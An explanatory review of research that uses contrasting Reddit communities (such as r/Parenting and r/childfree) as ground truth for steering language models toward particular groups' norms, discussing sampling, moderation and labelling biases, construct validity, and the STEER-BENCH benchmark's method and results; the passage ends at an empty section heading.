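# Online community differences as ground truth for aligning language models with particular populations

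## Why researchers use subreddits to stand for groups of people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to continue text and then learn from human judgments how to answer people. In the common form of this later training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Developers fit a single reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will like, to all these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this pooling of judgments as standard practice. Pooling does little harm where people broadly want the same thing, such as a correct sum, but people want different things on immigration or child-rearing, and the result can be a compromise that suits no group in particular. Researchers who want models to reflect particular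 groups' norms therefore need data on what those groups think, and many of them take it from Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of separate forums.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, observed that preference training assumes a model should fit the "average" preference and treats the variation around it as noise. An example from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, shows how much this can reduce the value people get from a model's answers. Two groups of equal size prefer different answers, and each gets a value of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other. If a model gives everyone the first answer with probability p and the second otherwise, one group gets p on average and the other gets 1 − p, so the mean is 1/2 whatever p is. A model that knows which group it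 is serving can give each group its preferred answer, which raises the mean to 1.

Real preferences overlap more than that. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to measure distortion, which is the value a group could get from the best single mix of answers divided by the value it gets from the trained system. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under a method that ignored group membership and 1.08 under one that used it, so the group got roughly 78% and 93% of the benchmark value, respectively. The loss is moderate, at least for coffee, but losses can accumulate for the same people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, who gets a model that is wrong on all three.

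One remedy is to ask each group directly. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, on a scale that few research groups can afford. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, which had been professionally translated. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of the participants' preferences on two broad dimensions of values. The team, most of it at Meta, then collected a separate training set of 233,319 comparisons. But researchers can learn little from five national samples about smaller groups such as vegans or the parents of toddlers. PRISM, an earlier dataset that *Hidden Consensus* cites, covered 1,500 people from 75 countries, an average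 of twenty per country.

*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists other weaknesses of surveys: they are slow and expensive, some people don't respond, and some adjust their answers to look respectable. The paper instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write questions and answers from Reddit comments, which cost about $2 for a set of political communities and about $5 for a set of diet communities. The low cost explains the appeal, though the comparison with surveys is a little unfair, since a survey buys people's own answers and these fees buy a model's reading of comments people had already written for other purposes.

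### The forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems serve people with different values instead of fitting one average preference. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms, which later reviews such as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) have kept. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

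- **Overton pluralism** takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable. The model sets out every reasonable answer: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism** asks the model to answer from one specified perspective. Given a question x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, the response should faithfully reflect a. A user might tell the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the test is whether the answer follows that priority.
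- **Distributional pluralism** asks the model to give each answer as often as a given population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should fall in those proportions. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for group g, and the right side is the share of people in g who give it.

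Steerability is how far prompting or training can move a model's answers towards a named group. Population-specific alignment aims to make the answers match that group's norms or opinions.

Both of these require the researcher to specify whose judgments count, and national averages are not enough. Wu and Bodhwani show why with a hypothetical population made up of two equal-sized groups. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures matches the population's overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

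Data from online communities are mainly useful for steerable and distributional pluralism. A forum gives researchers a named group to steer a model towards. Its votes also look like a record of how popular different answers are. Such a record is valuable because, as Sorensen and colleagues noted, it is unclear whether data on response frequencies exist for many open-ended questions. Overton pluralism requires a list of all the defensible views, which two forums chosen for their disagreement are unlikely to provide.

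Another argument, about scale, comes from *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), a test that covers 6,919 subreddits. Lin and Wei call communities a "middle ground" between one model for everybody, which pushes minority norms aside, and a model for each individual, which is expensive and short of data. They assume that members of a community largely share values, a premise they take from social theory about what holds groups together.

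### How Reddit works

Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Its forums, called subreddits, have names that begin with "r/". Each has a topic, members and its own rules, which volunteer moderators enforce. A user starts a discussion with a post, and others can reply to the post or to each other's comments.

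Users can vote each post and comment up or down, and the net score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Comments with the highest score appear at the top by default, according to the guide *What Is Reddit?*, though readers can choose to see the newest first, or the "controversial" ones with many votes in both directions. The score thus records how earlier readers reacted and affects what later readers see. But a vote is not a clear sign of agreement. According to a company blog post, Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit’s Rating System*, the site's conventions are that users should upvote whatever contributes to the conversation and downvote whatever does not, whether or not they agree with it.

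Researchers who download Reddit data through the site's data interface get the net score without the upvote and downvote counts behind it. In Lin and Wei's example, ten upvotes against five downvotes give the same score as 100 against 95, although two thirds of voters approved in the first case and just over half in the second.

Moderators can remove posts and comments and ban users. He et al. dropped everything that authors or moderators had deleted. This was a sensible cleaning step, but it meant that their models learned only from what the moderators had left up. The comments also contain nothing from lurkers, who read a forum without writing in it.

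People who post on Reddit use pseudonyms, so a researcher usually has no reliable record of their age, sex or country, and cannot easily tell whether one person runs two accounts or writes in two opposing forums. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a test built on pairs of subreddits, describes Reddit's overall user base as English-speaking, relatively comfortable with technology, and concentrated in certain regions and age groups.

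*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) notes that new subreddits often form when part of a community drifts away from the rest because of narrower topics, different kinds of people, different values or different rules. In one of its examples, an answer about immigration may do well in r/askliberal and badly in r/Conservative because the voters hold different values. In another, r/AskHistorians and r/History take similar questions, but r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/History enforces no such rule. A historian who belongs to both could therefore vote differently in each without changing her views.

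### From a pair of forums to a label

A community contrast is a difference between two or more online communities on the same topic, used as evidence that their norms differ. One of the 30 pairs that Chen and colleagues use is r/Parenting, for people raising children, and r/childfree, for people who have decided not to have any. Suppose a researcher wants to know what these two groups think about restaurants that ban young children, and finds that most comments on the subject in r/childfree support the bans while most in r/Parenting oppose them.

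Researchers use subreddit comments as a proxy for a group's opinions, but the comments come only from people who chose to post.

To score a language model, a researcher also needs a reference answer for each forum. She could give another language model a sample of comments from r/childfree and have it choose the answer that fits the forum. This produces a silver label, a reference answer that comes from a model or an automatic rule rather than from the people it is meant to describe. A gold label comes from human judges, but the name is misleading because the judges may not belong to the group. A gold label for r/childfree could come from four people who know Reddit well and have children. He and colleagues call their model-written answers "semi-ground truths", which is perhaps a more candid term.

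### From partisan tweets to subreddit benchmarks

The approach began on Twitter. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) built one model of Republican users and another of Democratic users. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then fine-tuned (trained further) a copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on about 4.7 million tweets from each side. To find a party's attitude to Joe Biden, for example, they had its model continue the words "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, used a program to rate each result as negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the ratings.

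The researchers checked the models' answers against the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters that asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate public figures and social groups from 0 to 100. The tweets stopped on the day the survey began, so they could not contain its results. The models correctly picked the party with the higher average rating on 97% of 30 items.

That figure comes from the best of four prompt wordings; the others scored between 85% and 96%. A plain search for tweets that mention the person's surname or the group, scored with the same kind of sentiment program, got 28 of the 30 items right, so the fine-tuned models gained about one item. Always answering "Democrats" would have got 21 right. The main test also measures only which of two parties likes someone more, not by how much. Jiang and colleagues concluded from this that one could query the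 worldview of "any group of people" given enough of its social media discussion or media diet, which is a large generalization from two American parties whose quarrels are unusually public. They added that such a model is an entry point and no substitute for engaging with the community.

Later researchers moved to Reddit, where communities are already named, and changed how they determined the correct answers. For five political and three diet subreddits, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write the test answers and human annotators check them. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues used votes, gathering more than a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits in which one comment had clearly outscored the other. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 extended both methods. Chen and colleagues used model-written answers, while Lin and Wei used votes. Moderation provides another kind of label, in which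 comments that moderators removed count as violating the community's norms and comments they left up count as acceptable.

### Text, members and population

Suppose a researcher labels r/childfree "in favour" of letting restaurants refuse children. The label may describe the visible comments, and anyone can check that by reading them. It may describe the subreddit's members, including lurkers and people whose comments the moderators removed. Or it may describe adults who have chosen not to have children, most of whom have presumably never opened the forum.

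A subreddit's text can misrepresent its members, for instance if a few angry regulars write most of the comments. The members can also differ from the population they are meant to represent, because people who join a forum about not having children probably feel more strongly about the matter than people who simply have none.

Published work often moves from claims about a forum to claims about a whole population. For example, He and colleagues introduce their method as a way to build "digital twins" of populations, but they measure agreement with answers drawn from the comments of eight subreddits. Chen and colleagues speak of "population-specific" steering, and say in their limitations that the results may not carry over to populations less active online. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a community as an ordinary demographic subgroup, since its character may come from shared practices,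 norms or who chose to join. Their review includes work on communities in its main classification only if the work names a human target and has empirical evidence about it. For a claim about a whole population, that evidence has to come from outside the forum, as it did when Jiang and colleagues compared their two models with a survey of voters.

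## What must be true for a community difference to count as a difference in norms

Without an outside survey to check against, a researcher who moves from "these two subreddits gave different answers" to "these two groups have different norms" relies on five premises:

1. The group she wants to describe is the subreddit's membership.
2. The people who post speak for the members.
3. The comments still visible when she collects them reflect the comments people posted.
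4. The label summarises those visible comments correctly.
5. The difference that remains is one of norms, and not of topic, style, type of question or forum rules.

A claim about a wider population also requires that the forum's members resemble that population. A claim about the forum's text requires much less, mainly a correct summary of the comments. Any of the five premises can fail while the others hold. Some failures exaggerate the difference between two groups, and others hide it.

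### Kinds of norm

Researchers use "norm" loosely. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) uses a stricter definition from social science. Values are broad goals, such as equality, that people hold across situations. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular setting or role, such as disclosing one's sources. Moral judgments, such as that lying is wrong, carry a stronger sense of obligation and blame.

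A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do or say, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Both differ from a personal preference, which is what one member would like, and from an opinion, which is what one member believes. For example, members of r/AskMen might discuss who pays on a first date. If most of them pay, that is a descriptive norm. If they would think less of a man who didn't, that is an injunctive norm. One member may still prefer to split the bill and be of the opinion that the custom is unfair. All four could appear in one thread, and a reader who sees only the label "the man should pay" cannot tell which of them it came from.

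The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Dönmez and Falenska consider especially relevant to norms, also considers what people believe about each other. In her view, a man follows a social norm when he expects other men to pay, thinks that others expect him to pay, and prefers to pay as long as both are true. If he would still pay after learning that no other men did and that nobody expected him to, he has a personal habit or principle. Forum comments seldom show which it is, because few people who write "I always pay" say what would make them stop.

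In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) measured how much people's own choices differ from the norms they perceive. They used the recruitment website Prolific to find 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read seven of 63 scenarios in which a local custom conflicted with what the main character wanted. A typical conflict would be a guest at an Indian meal wanting to start while the food is hot rather than wait for the host. Participants said what they would do in the character's place and, separately, what would be socially appropriate, choosing each time between following the custom and following the preference. This gave 4,098 valid judgments.

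For each country, the researchers subtracted the share of people who called the preference appropriate from the share who chose it for themselves. The result was positive in Brazil and India, where people allowed themselves more freedom than they thought society did, and slightly positive in the United Kingdom. It was negative in the United States and South Africa, where people were stricter with themselves than with others. The gaps were modest overall. The country where a scenario took place was the strongest predictor of the answers. Which of the two questions was asked had a modest effect that differed significantly between the participants' countries.

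The modest size of the error is reassuring for anyone who infers norms from people's stated choices, but the error ran in opposite directions in Brazil and the United States. A researcher comparing two groups could ignore it only if personal choices misstated the permissiveness of both groups' norms by the same amount in the same direction. The figures also average over many scenarios, so larger gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The study compared countries, and participants did not answer as members of a forum.

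Participants in the same study agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with older findings that people see more variety within their own group than in other groups. If the same holds for forums, an outsider who labels r/AskMen will tend to see more consensus there than its members do, which matters when choosing who should write the labels.

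### Members, posters and the comments that remain

The premise that the group of interest is the membership is hard to apply to r/AskConservatives. The forum's name invites questions from people who are not conservatives, so many askers are probably outsiders, and some presumably stay to argue with the answers. The "membership" might then mean everybody who has joined, everybody who takes part, or only the conservatives who reply. Chen and colleagues pair the forum with r/AskALiberal and treat every post and comment as a document of the subreddit in which it appeared, so a liberal's sceptical question counts as text from r/AskConservatives.

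Comments from outsiders can make a real difference between two groups look smaller. Suppose 80% of conservatives and 20% of liberals favour some policy, and 40% of the comments in each forum come from the other side. The share of comments in favour is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% in r/AskConservatives and 44% in r/AskALiberal. The gap is 60 points between the groups but only 12 points between the forums. Where a forum lets users identify themselves as conservative, a researcher could avoid this by keeping only those users' replies, but she would then be describing a different group from the forum's membership.

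The more serious doubt about r/AskWomen and r/AskMen is whether the people who post represent the other members. A question about bad first dates attracts people who have had one. Imagine a forum of 1,000 members, of whom 200 strongly object to something and 800 do not mind it. If one in five objectors comments, and one in a hundred of the others does, the thread will contain 40 objections and 8 comments from people who do not mind. A reader would conclude that 83% of members object, when only 20% do, even though everyone was honest and no moderator intervened. Members who keep quiet because they believe the others disagree would make the thread even less representative.

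Moderation can make the comments a researcher collects differ from the comments people posted. To take an invented example, suppose that 30% of the comments in both r/science and r/philosophy rely on personal anecdotes, and that only the r/science moderators remove them. The remaining comments would suggest that people in r/science never argue from anecdote, which is false of the members but correctly reflects what the moderators disapprove of. Chen and colleagues dropped moderated comments from their data, which removed the most direct evidence of disapproval.

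### One answer for each community

Even when the comments are complete and representative, someone still has to turn them into a label. Benchmarks usually use one right answer per community, which can greatly distort the size of a difference. Suppose 55% of one community and 45% of another agree with a statement. If each label records the majority view, the first community is labeled "agrees" and the second "disagrees", so a 10-point gap appears as complete opposition.

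The two communities in this example are nearly identical. The chance that two people disagree is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% if one is drawn at random from each community, and 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% if both are drawn from the same one. Knowing that two people come from different communities therefore barely helps predict whether they will disagree.

Majority labels can also hide large differences. If 95% of one community and 55% of the other agree, both get the label "agrees", although the gap is 40 points, four times as wide as in the previous example. A researcher who counts how often two forums' labels differ is therefore counting how often 50% falls between their rates of agreement.

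The labels would also be unstable. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each subreddit at a time. If each comment takes a clear side and is an independent draw from a community where 55% agree, a sample of 50 shows the correct majority about 72% of the time, a tie 9% and the wrong majority 20%. Both communities' samples show the correct majority only about 51% of the time.

Errors of this kind are random, and a researcher can reduce them by drawing more comments. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which more data cannot fix. If GPT-4o tends to mistake jokes in r/AskMen for hostility, it will do so in every sample. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect GPT-4o's interpretation of each community and that some questions may have more than one plausible answer.

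The answer format can affect a model's labels as much as its knowledge does. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 3,323 norms, some universal and some specific to one of 49 countries. When the models had to label each norm as universal or specific, their main error was to treat universal norms as local, which the worst model did 70% of the time. When the researchers asked about candidate countries one by one, that error nearly vanished, but the models tended to tie local norms to the wrong countries as well, in up to 33% of cases. The tests covered countries, but anyone using a model to label subreddits has to make a similar choice of format.

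A better label for the example would be both percentages, 55 and 45, with a margin of error. Such labels would also test models more strictly. Borah and colleagues found that a model could often choose the same option as most participants and still misjudge how many chose it. They also checked whether models' answers varied more on the scenarios that divided people, and the best correlation was only 0.24. A benchmark that stores only the majority answer would miss both failures.

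### Topics, products and house rules

Even if the comments are representative and the summary is accurate, two forums may differ in something other than norms. Members of r/apple and r/Android will give different answers about where they get their apps because they use different phones. Someone who switches from an iPhone to an Android phone will give new answers without having changed her mind about anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that technology and music were hard for the models because these subjects involve "preferences rather than ideologies". Another possible reason is that a forum's members share no norm on many of these questions.

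People in r/science and r/philosophy may interpret the same question differently. If asked whether humans have free will, a commenter in r/science might describe an experiment on the timing of brain activity, while one in r/philosophy might ask what "free" means. The two could agree on everything and would still choose different answers to a multiple-choice question that offered "it depends on the evidence" and "it depends on the definition".

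Comments on the same topic may still answer different questions. Chen and colleagues used software that groups comments with similar meanings, and kept the groups to which both forums had contributed at least 200 comments. One of the groups for r/AskWomen and r/AskMen is about compliments. In r/AskMen the thread behind it might be "What is the best compliment you ever got?", and in r/AskWomen "Do you ever compliment strangers?" Replies to the first would describe a memory, while replies to the second would describe a habit. To compare norms, a researcher would want people in both forums to answer the same question.

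The way researchers obtain the questions can itself add differences. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for questions "that members from different subreddits would answer differently". This is sensible for testing whether a model can tell two communities apart, but it makes the questions a poor sample of what the communities think. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If exactly half the people in each community agree with a statement, samples of 50 comments from each will still differ by 10 percentage points or more about 37% of the time, and a model told to find contrasts may pick that statement.

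A simple check would be to split the comments of r/apple into two random halves, treat them as two communities, and run the whole procedure on them. Any contrast it produced would be false, and the number of false contrasts would give a baseline for pairs of real communities. Wu and Bodhwani similarly recommend that tests of models include questions that the groups answer alike, since a model that produces differences there is spreading stereotypes.

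### Construct validity

These worries are about construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought it to computer science. In one of the paper's examples, US health-care programmes used the cost of past care as a proxy to identify the patients with the greatest needs. But cost depends on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

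For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence. The table applies their seven facets of validity to labels for r/AskWomen and r/AskMen.

| Facet | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Show a sample of labels to regular users of both forums. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Compare the questions with everything the forums discuss, including subjects on which they agree. |
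| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same concept? | Ask members directly and compare their answers with the labels. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other concepts by accident? | See whether forums that differ only in topic or style produce equally large contrasts. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict relevant facts that played no part in making it? | Predict which new answers the members of each forum will approve of. |
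| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit well-founded expectations? | Check that the forums differ more over dating than over pizza, both of which they discuss. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | See whether women and men get stereotyped answers from a model trained on the labels. |

Researchers can easily mistake weaker evidence for predictive or convergent validity. Predictive validity requires more than success on held-out data. If a model trained on some of GPT-4o's labels for r/AskMen can predict the rest, that is evidence that the labels follow a pattern, but the pattern could be GPT-4o's own. Convergent validity depends on the quality of the other measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending will agree if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, regardless of what arrests leave out. Similarly, human annotators and GPT-4o may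 agree about r/AskMen because they have the same idea of what men are like.

A measurement also has to be reliable, which means that repeating it gives a similar result. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the model more than his teaching. Reliability is easy to test for subreddit labels by drawing new comments, generating the labels again and counting how often they change.

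Work on language models generally often skips such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, and contested concepts were common in alignment benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

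### When biases cancel out

Comparing two communities can avoid many of these problems. A researcher who wants to know whether members of r/AskConservatives are more opposed to gun control than members of r/AskALiberal does not need the exact level of opposition in either forum. If posts in both forums overstate members' opposition by the same amount, the difference between the forums is still correct.

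In symbols, let p be the true share of members who agree with a statement and b the error in the measured share, with subscripts for communities A and B. Then:

measured gap = (p_A + b_A) − (p_B + b_B) = (p_A − p_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the true shares are 50% and 40% and both measurements are 15 points too high, the researcher sees 65% and 55%, which are both wrong, but the 10-point gap between them is correct. This is an advantage of comparing two forums on the same site, because whatever makes Reddit users different from other people may affect both forums in much the same way.

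The defence fails when the errors differ. If A's figure is 20 points too high and B's only 5, the researcher sees 70% and 45%, a gap of 25 points instead of the true 10. If the errors are reversed, she sees 55% and 60% and concludes that B agrees more. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Anyone who used the profiles to compare the sexes would overestimate the difference in height.

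A harder problem for the defence is that the same behaviour in two forums can produce opposite errors. Suppose that in the communities where 55% and 45% agree, people who hold the local majority view are twice as likely to post. Agreement among the comments rises to 1.10 / (1.10 + 0.45) = 71% in the first community and falls to 29% in the second, where the majority disagrees. The gap grows from 10 points to 42 even though members of both forums behave the same way. A researcher who argues that both forums have similar users and similar voting must therefore also show that the errors favour the same answer.

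When they do, the comparison is more reliable, though the size of the gap may still be wrong. Suppose that in both forums, people who agree with a statement are three times as likely to post as people who disagree. True shares of 50% and 20% then appear as 75% and 43%, so the gap stays close to 30 points. But true shares of 90% and 60%, also 30 points apart, appear as 96% and 82%, which cuts the gap by about half. The order of the communities is correct in both cases, so the data can support a claim that one group agrees more than another without supporting a claim about how much more.

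An error that is the same in both communities does not change the gap between them, but it can change their majority labels, because these depend on the level of agreement in each community. Suppose the true shares who agree are 55% and 45%, and both measurements are 10 points too high. The measured shares are then 65% and 55%. The gap is still 10 points, but both communities are now labelled "agrees", so the labels no longer show the difference.

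### Naming the group

Researchers can test these premises only after saying whose norms they mean. Two reviews from 2026 suggest that many papers on alignment leave this vague. In July, Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 in the main online archive of computational linguistics. They report that target populations are "frequently underdefined", but they base this on a close reading of some of the papers and give no count. Annotators also labeled each paper's goal from its abstract, most often as "underspecified". That label meant the abstract did not make clear how the system was supposed to behave, which is a separate problem from an undefined population.

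Wu and Bodhwani's review, which covers work up to October 2026, is stricter about communities. Its central table sorts studies by whose judgments define success: a whole population, a country or region, or a demographic subgroup. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 qualified. The table excludes work that defines its target as a community unless it separately evaluates one of those populations. The excluded works include COMPO, the vote-based study by Kumar and colleagues.

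This rule sorts papers without judging their quality, as Wu and Bodhwani make clear. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, built from people's own choices, is also outside the table because they do not specify which form of pluralism it serves.

Wu and Bodhwani list four choices behind any benchmark for pluralistic alignment: the concept, the population, the thing observed and the scoring method. For r/AskConservatives, a researcher might measure disapproval of certain behaviour (the concept) among self-described conservatives who answer questions there (the population), using their visible replies from 2024 (the thing observed) and reporting the percentage who disapprove (the score). This is narrower than "what conservatives think", and she knows whom to survey if she wants to check whether the label is right.

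## Labels written by a language model from contrasting subreddits

Members of a subreddit are hard to survey. When He and colleagues posted their questions in the subreddits they were studying, moderators removed the posts at once and in some cases banned the team's accounts, so the team used answers written by GPT-4o instead. A year later Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier project, applied a refined version of the procedure to 30 pairs of subreddits. Their benchmark, STEER-BENCH, tests whether a language model can answer as members of each subreddit in a pair would.

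### From comments to test questions

Chen and colleagues chose the pairs of subreddits from their knowledge of the subjects, with suggestions from a language model, and sorted them into 19 domains. Some pairs hold opposing views, such as r/atheism and r/Christianity, while others are just different, such as r/simpleliving and r/UnethicalLifeProTips. The researchers acknowledge that pairing communities oversimplifies subjects on which opinions form a continuum.

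For each community, they took up to 500,000 posts and comments from 2024, recent enough that few would be in the training data of the models they planned to test. Clustering software then found 347 topics that both sides of a pair discussed, with two to 20 per pair. Some are clear, such as the one with the keywords "gun, guns, shootings, firearms" for r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives, but others hardly count as topics. In more than half of the pairs, at least one is about arguing on Reddit, with keywords such as "comment", "post" and "read". One of the two topics shared by r/abortion and r/prolife has keywords that begin "your, it, to, this, with". Questions written from such comments may reveal little about what either side thinks of abortion.

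For each topic, the team sent GPT-4o four requests, each with a new sample of comments. A single request works like this:

1. The prompt contains the topic's keywords and 50 comments from each subreddit, under the names "r/A" and "r/B".
2. GPT-4o writes three open-ended questions and answers each one twice, once as members of r/A would and once as members of r/B would.
3. In the same reply, it writes two multiple-choice questions with four options each and picks the option that each side would choose. These picks are the silver labels.

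The prompt also instructed GPT-4o to rely on the comments and not on prior knowledge of the subreddits. Work by He and colleagues had used the same instruction but left the real names in the prompt, so hiding the names was an improvement. The benefit is limited, though, since GPT-4o can presumably identify r/Barca from 50 comments by Barcelona supporters.

For each of the 347 topics, four requests yield 12 open-ended questions and eight multiple-choice questions, each with two answers. The open-ended questions produce 8,328 demonstrations (24 × 347), which are examples that show a model how a community responds. The multiple-choice questions produce 5,552 question-answer pairs (16 × 347) from 2,776 different questions. The researchers discarded answers such as "unclear" or "not discussed", and their counts of the remaining question-answer pairs for the 30 pairs of subreddits add up to 5,441.

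Many of the questions are not about norms. One example in the paper comes from r/Feminism and r/MensRights, where people debated whether a woman alone in a forest is safer meeting a bear or a man. The multiple-choice question is "What comparison is often made between bears and men in this discussion?" A correct answer identifies what people talk about, which is at best a descriptive norm. The questions from He and colleagues are similarly mixed. They cover opinions on policy ("How should society address the issue of transgender athletes in sports?") and habits ("What do members of your subreddit often replace breakfast with?"). Another, "What is a realistic weight loss rate per week?", has a medical answer that does not depend on the forum.

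### How well models matched the labels

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models in five set-ups: no context, 12 demonstrations from the same community on other topics, the subreddit's name, 12 demonstrations on the same topic as the question, and the name together with the same-topic demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of silver labels that each of seven models matched. Random guessing among the four options would match 25%.

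| Model | No context | Other-topic examples | Name | Same-topic examples | Name and same-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
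| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

Most of the best score, just under 65%, does not come from steering, since Llama-3.3-70B scored almost 55% without knowing which community it was answering for. Without that information, a model can match at most one of the two labels when they differ, so Llama could not have exceeded 50% if GPT-4o had always given the two sides different answers. GPT-4o must therefore have given both sides the same answer to at least roughly a tenth of the questions. If the share is close to a tenth, Llama almost always chose an answer that GPT-4o had assigned to at least one side, and the test was in practice a choice between two answers. Telling the model about the community added about ten points, roughly a fifth of the gap between its no-context score and a perfect one.

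Some of those ten points may come from leakage, which means getting a test item right from clues that bypass the ability being tested. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and the test questions in the same replies, from the same comments. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with all 12 same-topic demonstrations in its prompt, three of them come from the reply that contained the question. In the example about bears, one demonstration includes the explanation that people who prefer the bear feel "safer from malicious intent". This gives the model information about r/Feminism, but also about how GPT-4o summarised that batch of comments. The same-topic set-up therefore partly tests agreement with GPT-4o's reading.

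Giving models the subreddit's name, which carries no such clue, raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by almost six points and Claude's by almost eight. This is the best evidence in the results that the labels contain real information about the communities, because GPT-4o wrote them without seeing the names, and Llama and Claude come from other companies. Same-topic demonstrations then added two to six points for Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, so leakage can explain only a small part of their scores. Claude's score was highest with the name alone.

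Some of the figures are unreliable. Chen and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's poor results to its largely non-English training. An error in collecting or reading the model's answers seems at least as likely, because a far smaller Qwen model scored 49% with no context. The paper also reports an average of 64.2% for Mistral-7B with same-topic examples, but the model's scores in the 19 domains, in the same set-up, are all 63% or lower. An average cannot be higher than all the scores it is based on, so one of the two sets of results must be wrong.

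The differences between domains are hard to interpret. Diet, religion and self-improvement were among the easiest, with the best models above 70%. Chen and colleagues name music and technology as the hardest, but technology was hard mainly for the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini matched 67% of the labels on technology and 61% on gender, and the larger Qwen and Llama models also did better on technology. The most striking gap between models is on abortion, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 81% and Llama-3.2-3B 28%. However, that domain has only 32 question-answer pairs, so Qwen's score means 26 correct answers, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%.

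Fine-tuning mostly worked less well than prompting. Chen and colleagues trained five of the smaller open models on each community's demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 56.5%, compared with 60.7% with examples in the prompt. Only the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, clearly gained, from 34.0% to 37.7%. The researchers suggest that a few hundred demonstrations per community were too few. However, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *VASTU* that fine-tuned models beat prompted ones when labels were based on votes.

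The newest model in these tests dates from February 2025, and there appear to be no published STEER-BENCH scores for later ones. The 65% therefore describes older models and is weak evidence of what current ones can do. *Handle with CARE* (2026), a newer test on 207 subreddits, used different measures, such as whether a model could reproduce each community's average attitude. Information about the community helped models there too, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro.

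### What the earlier experiment adds

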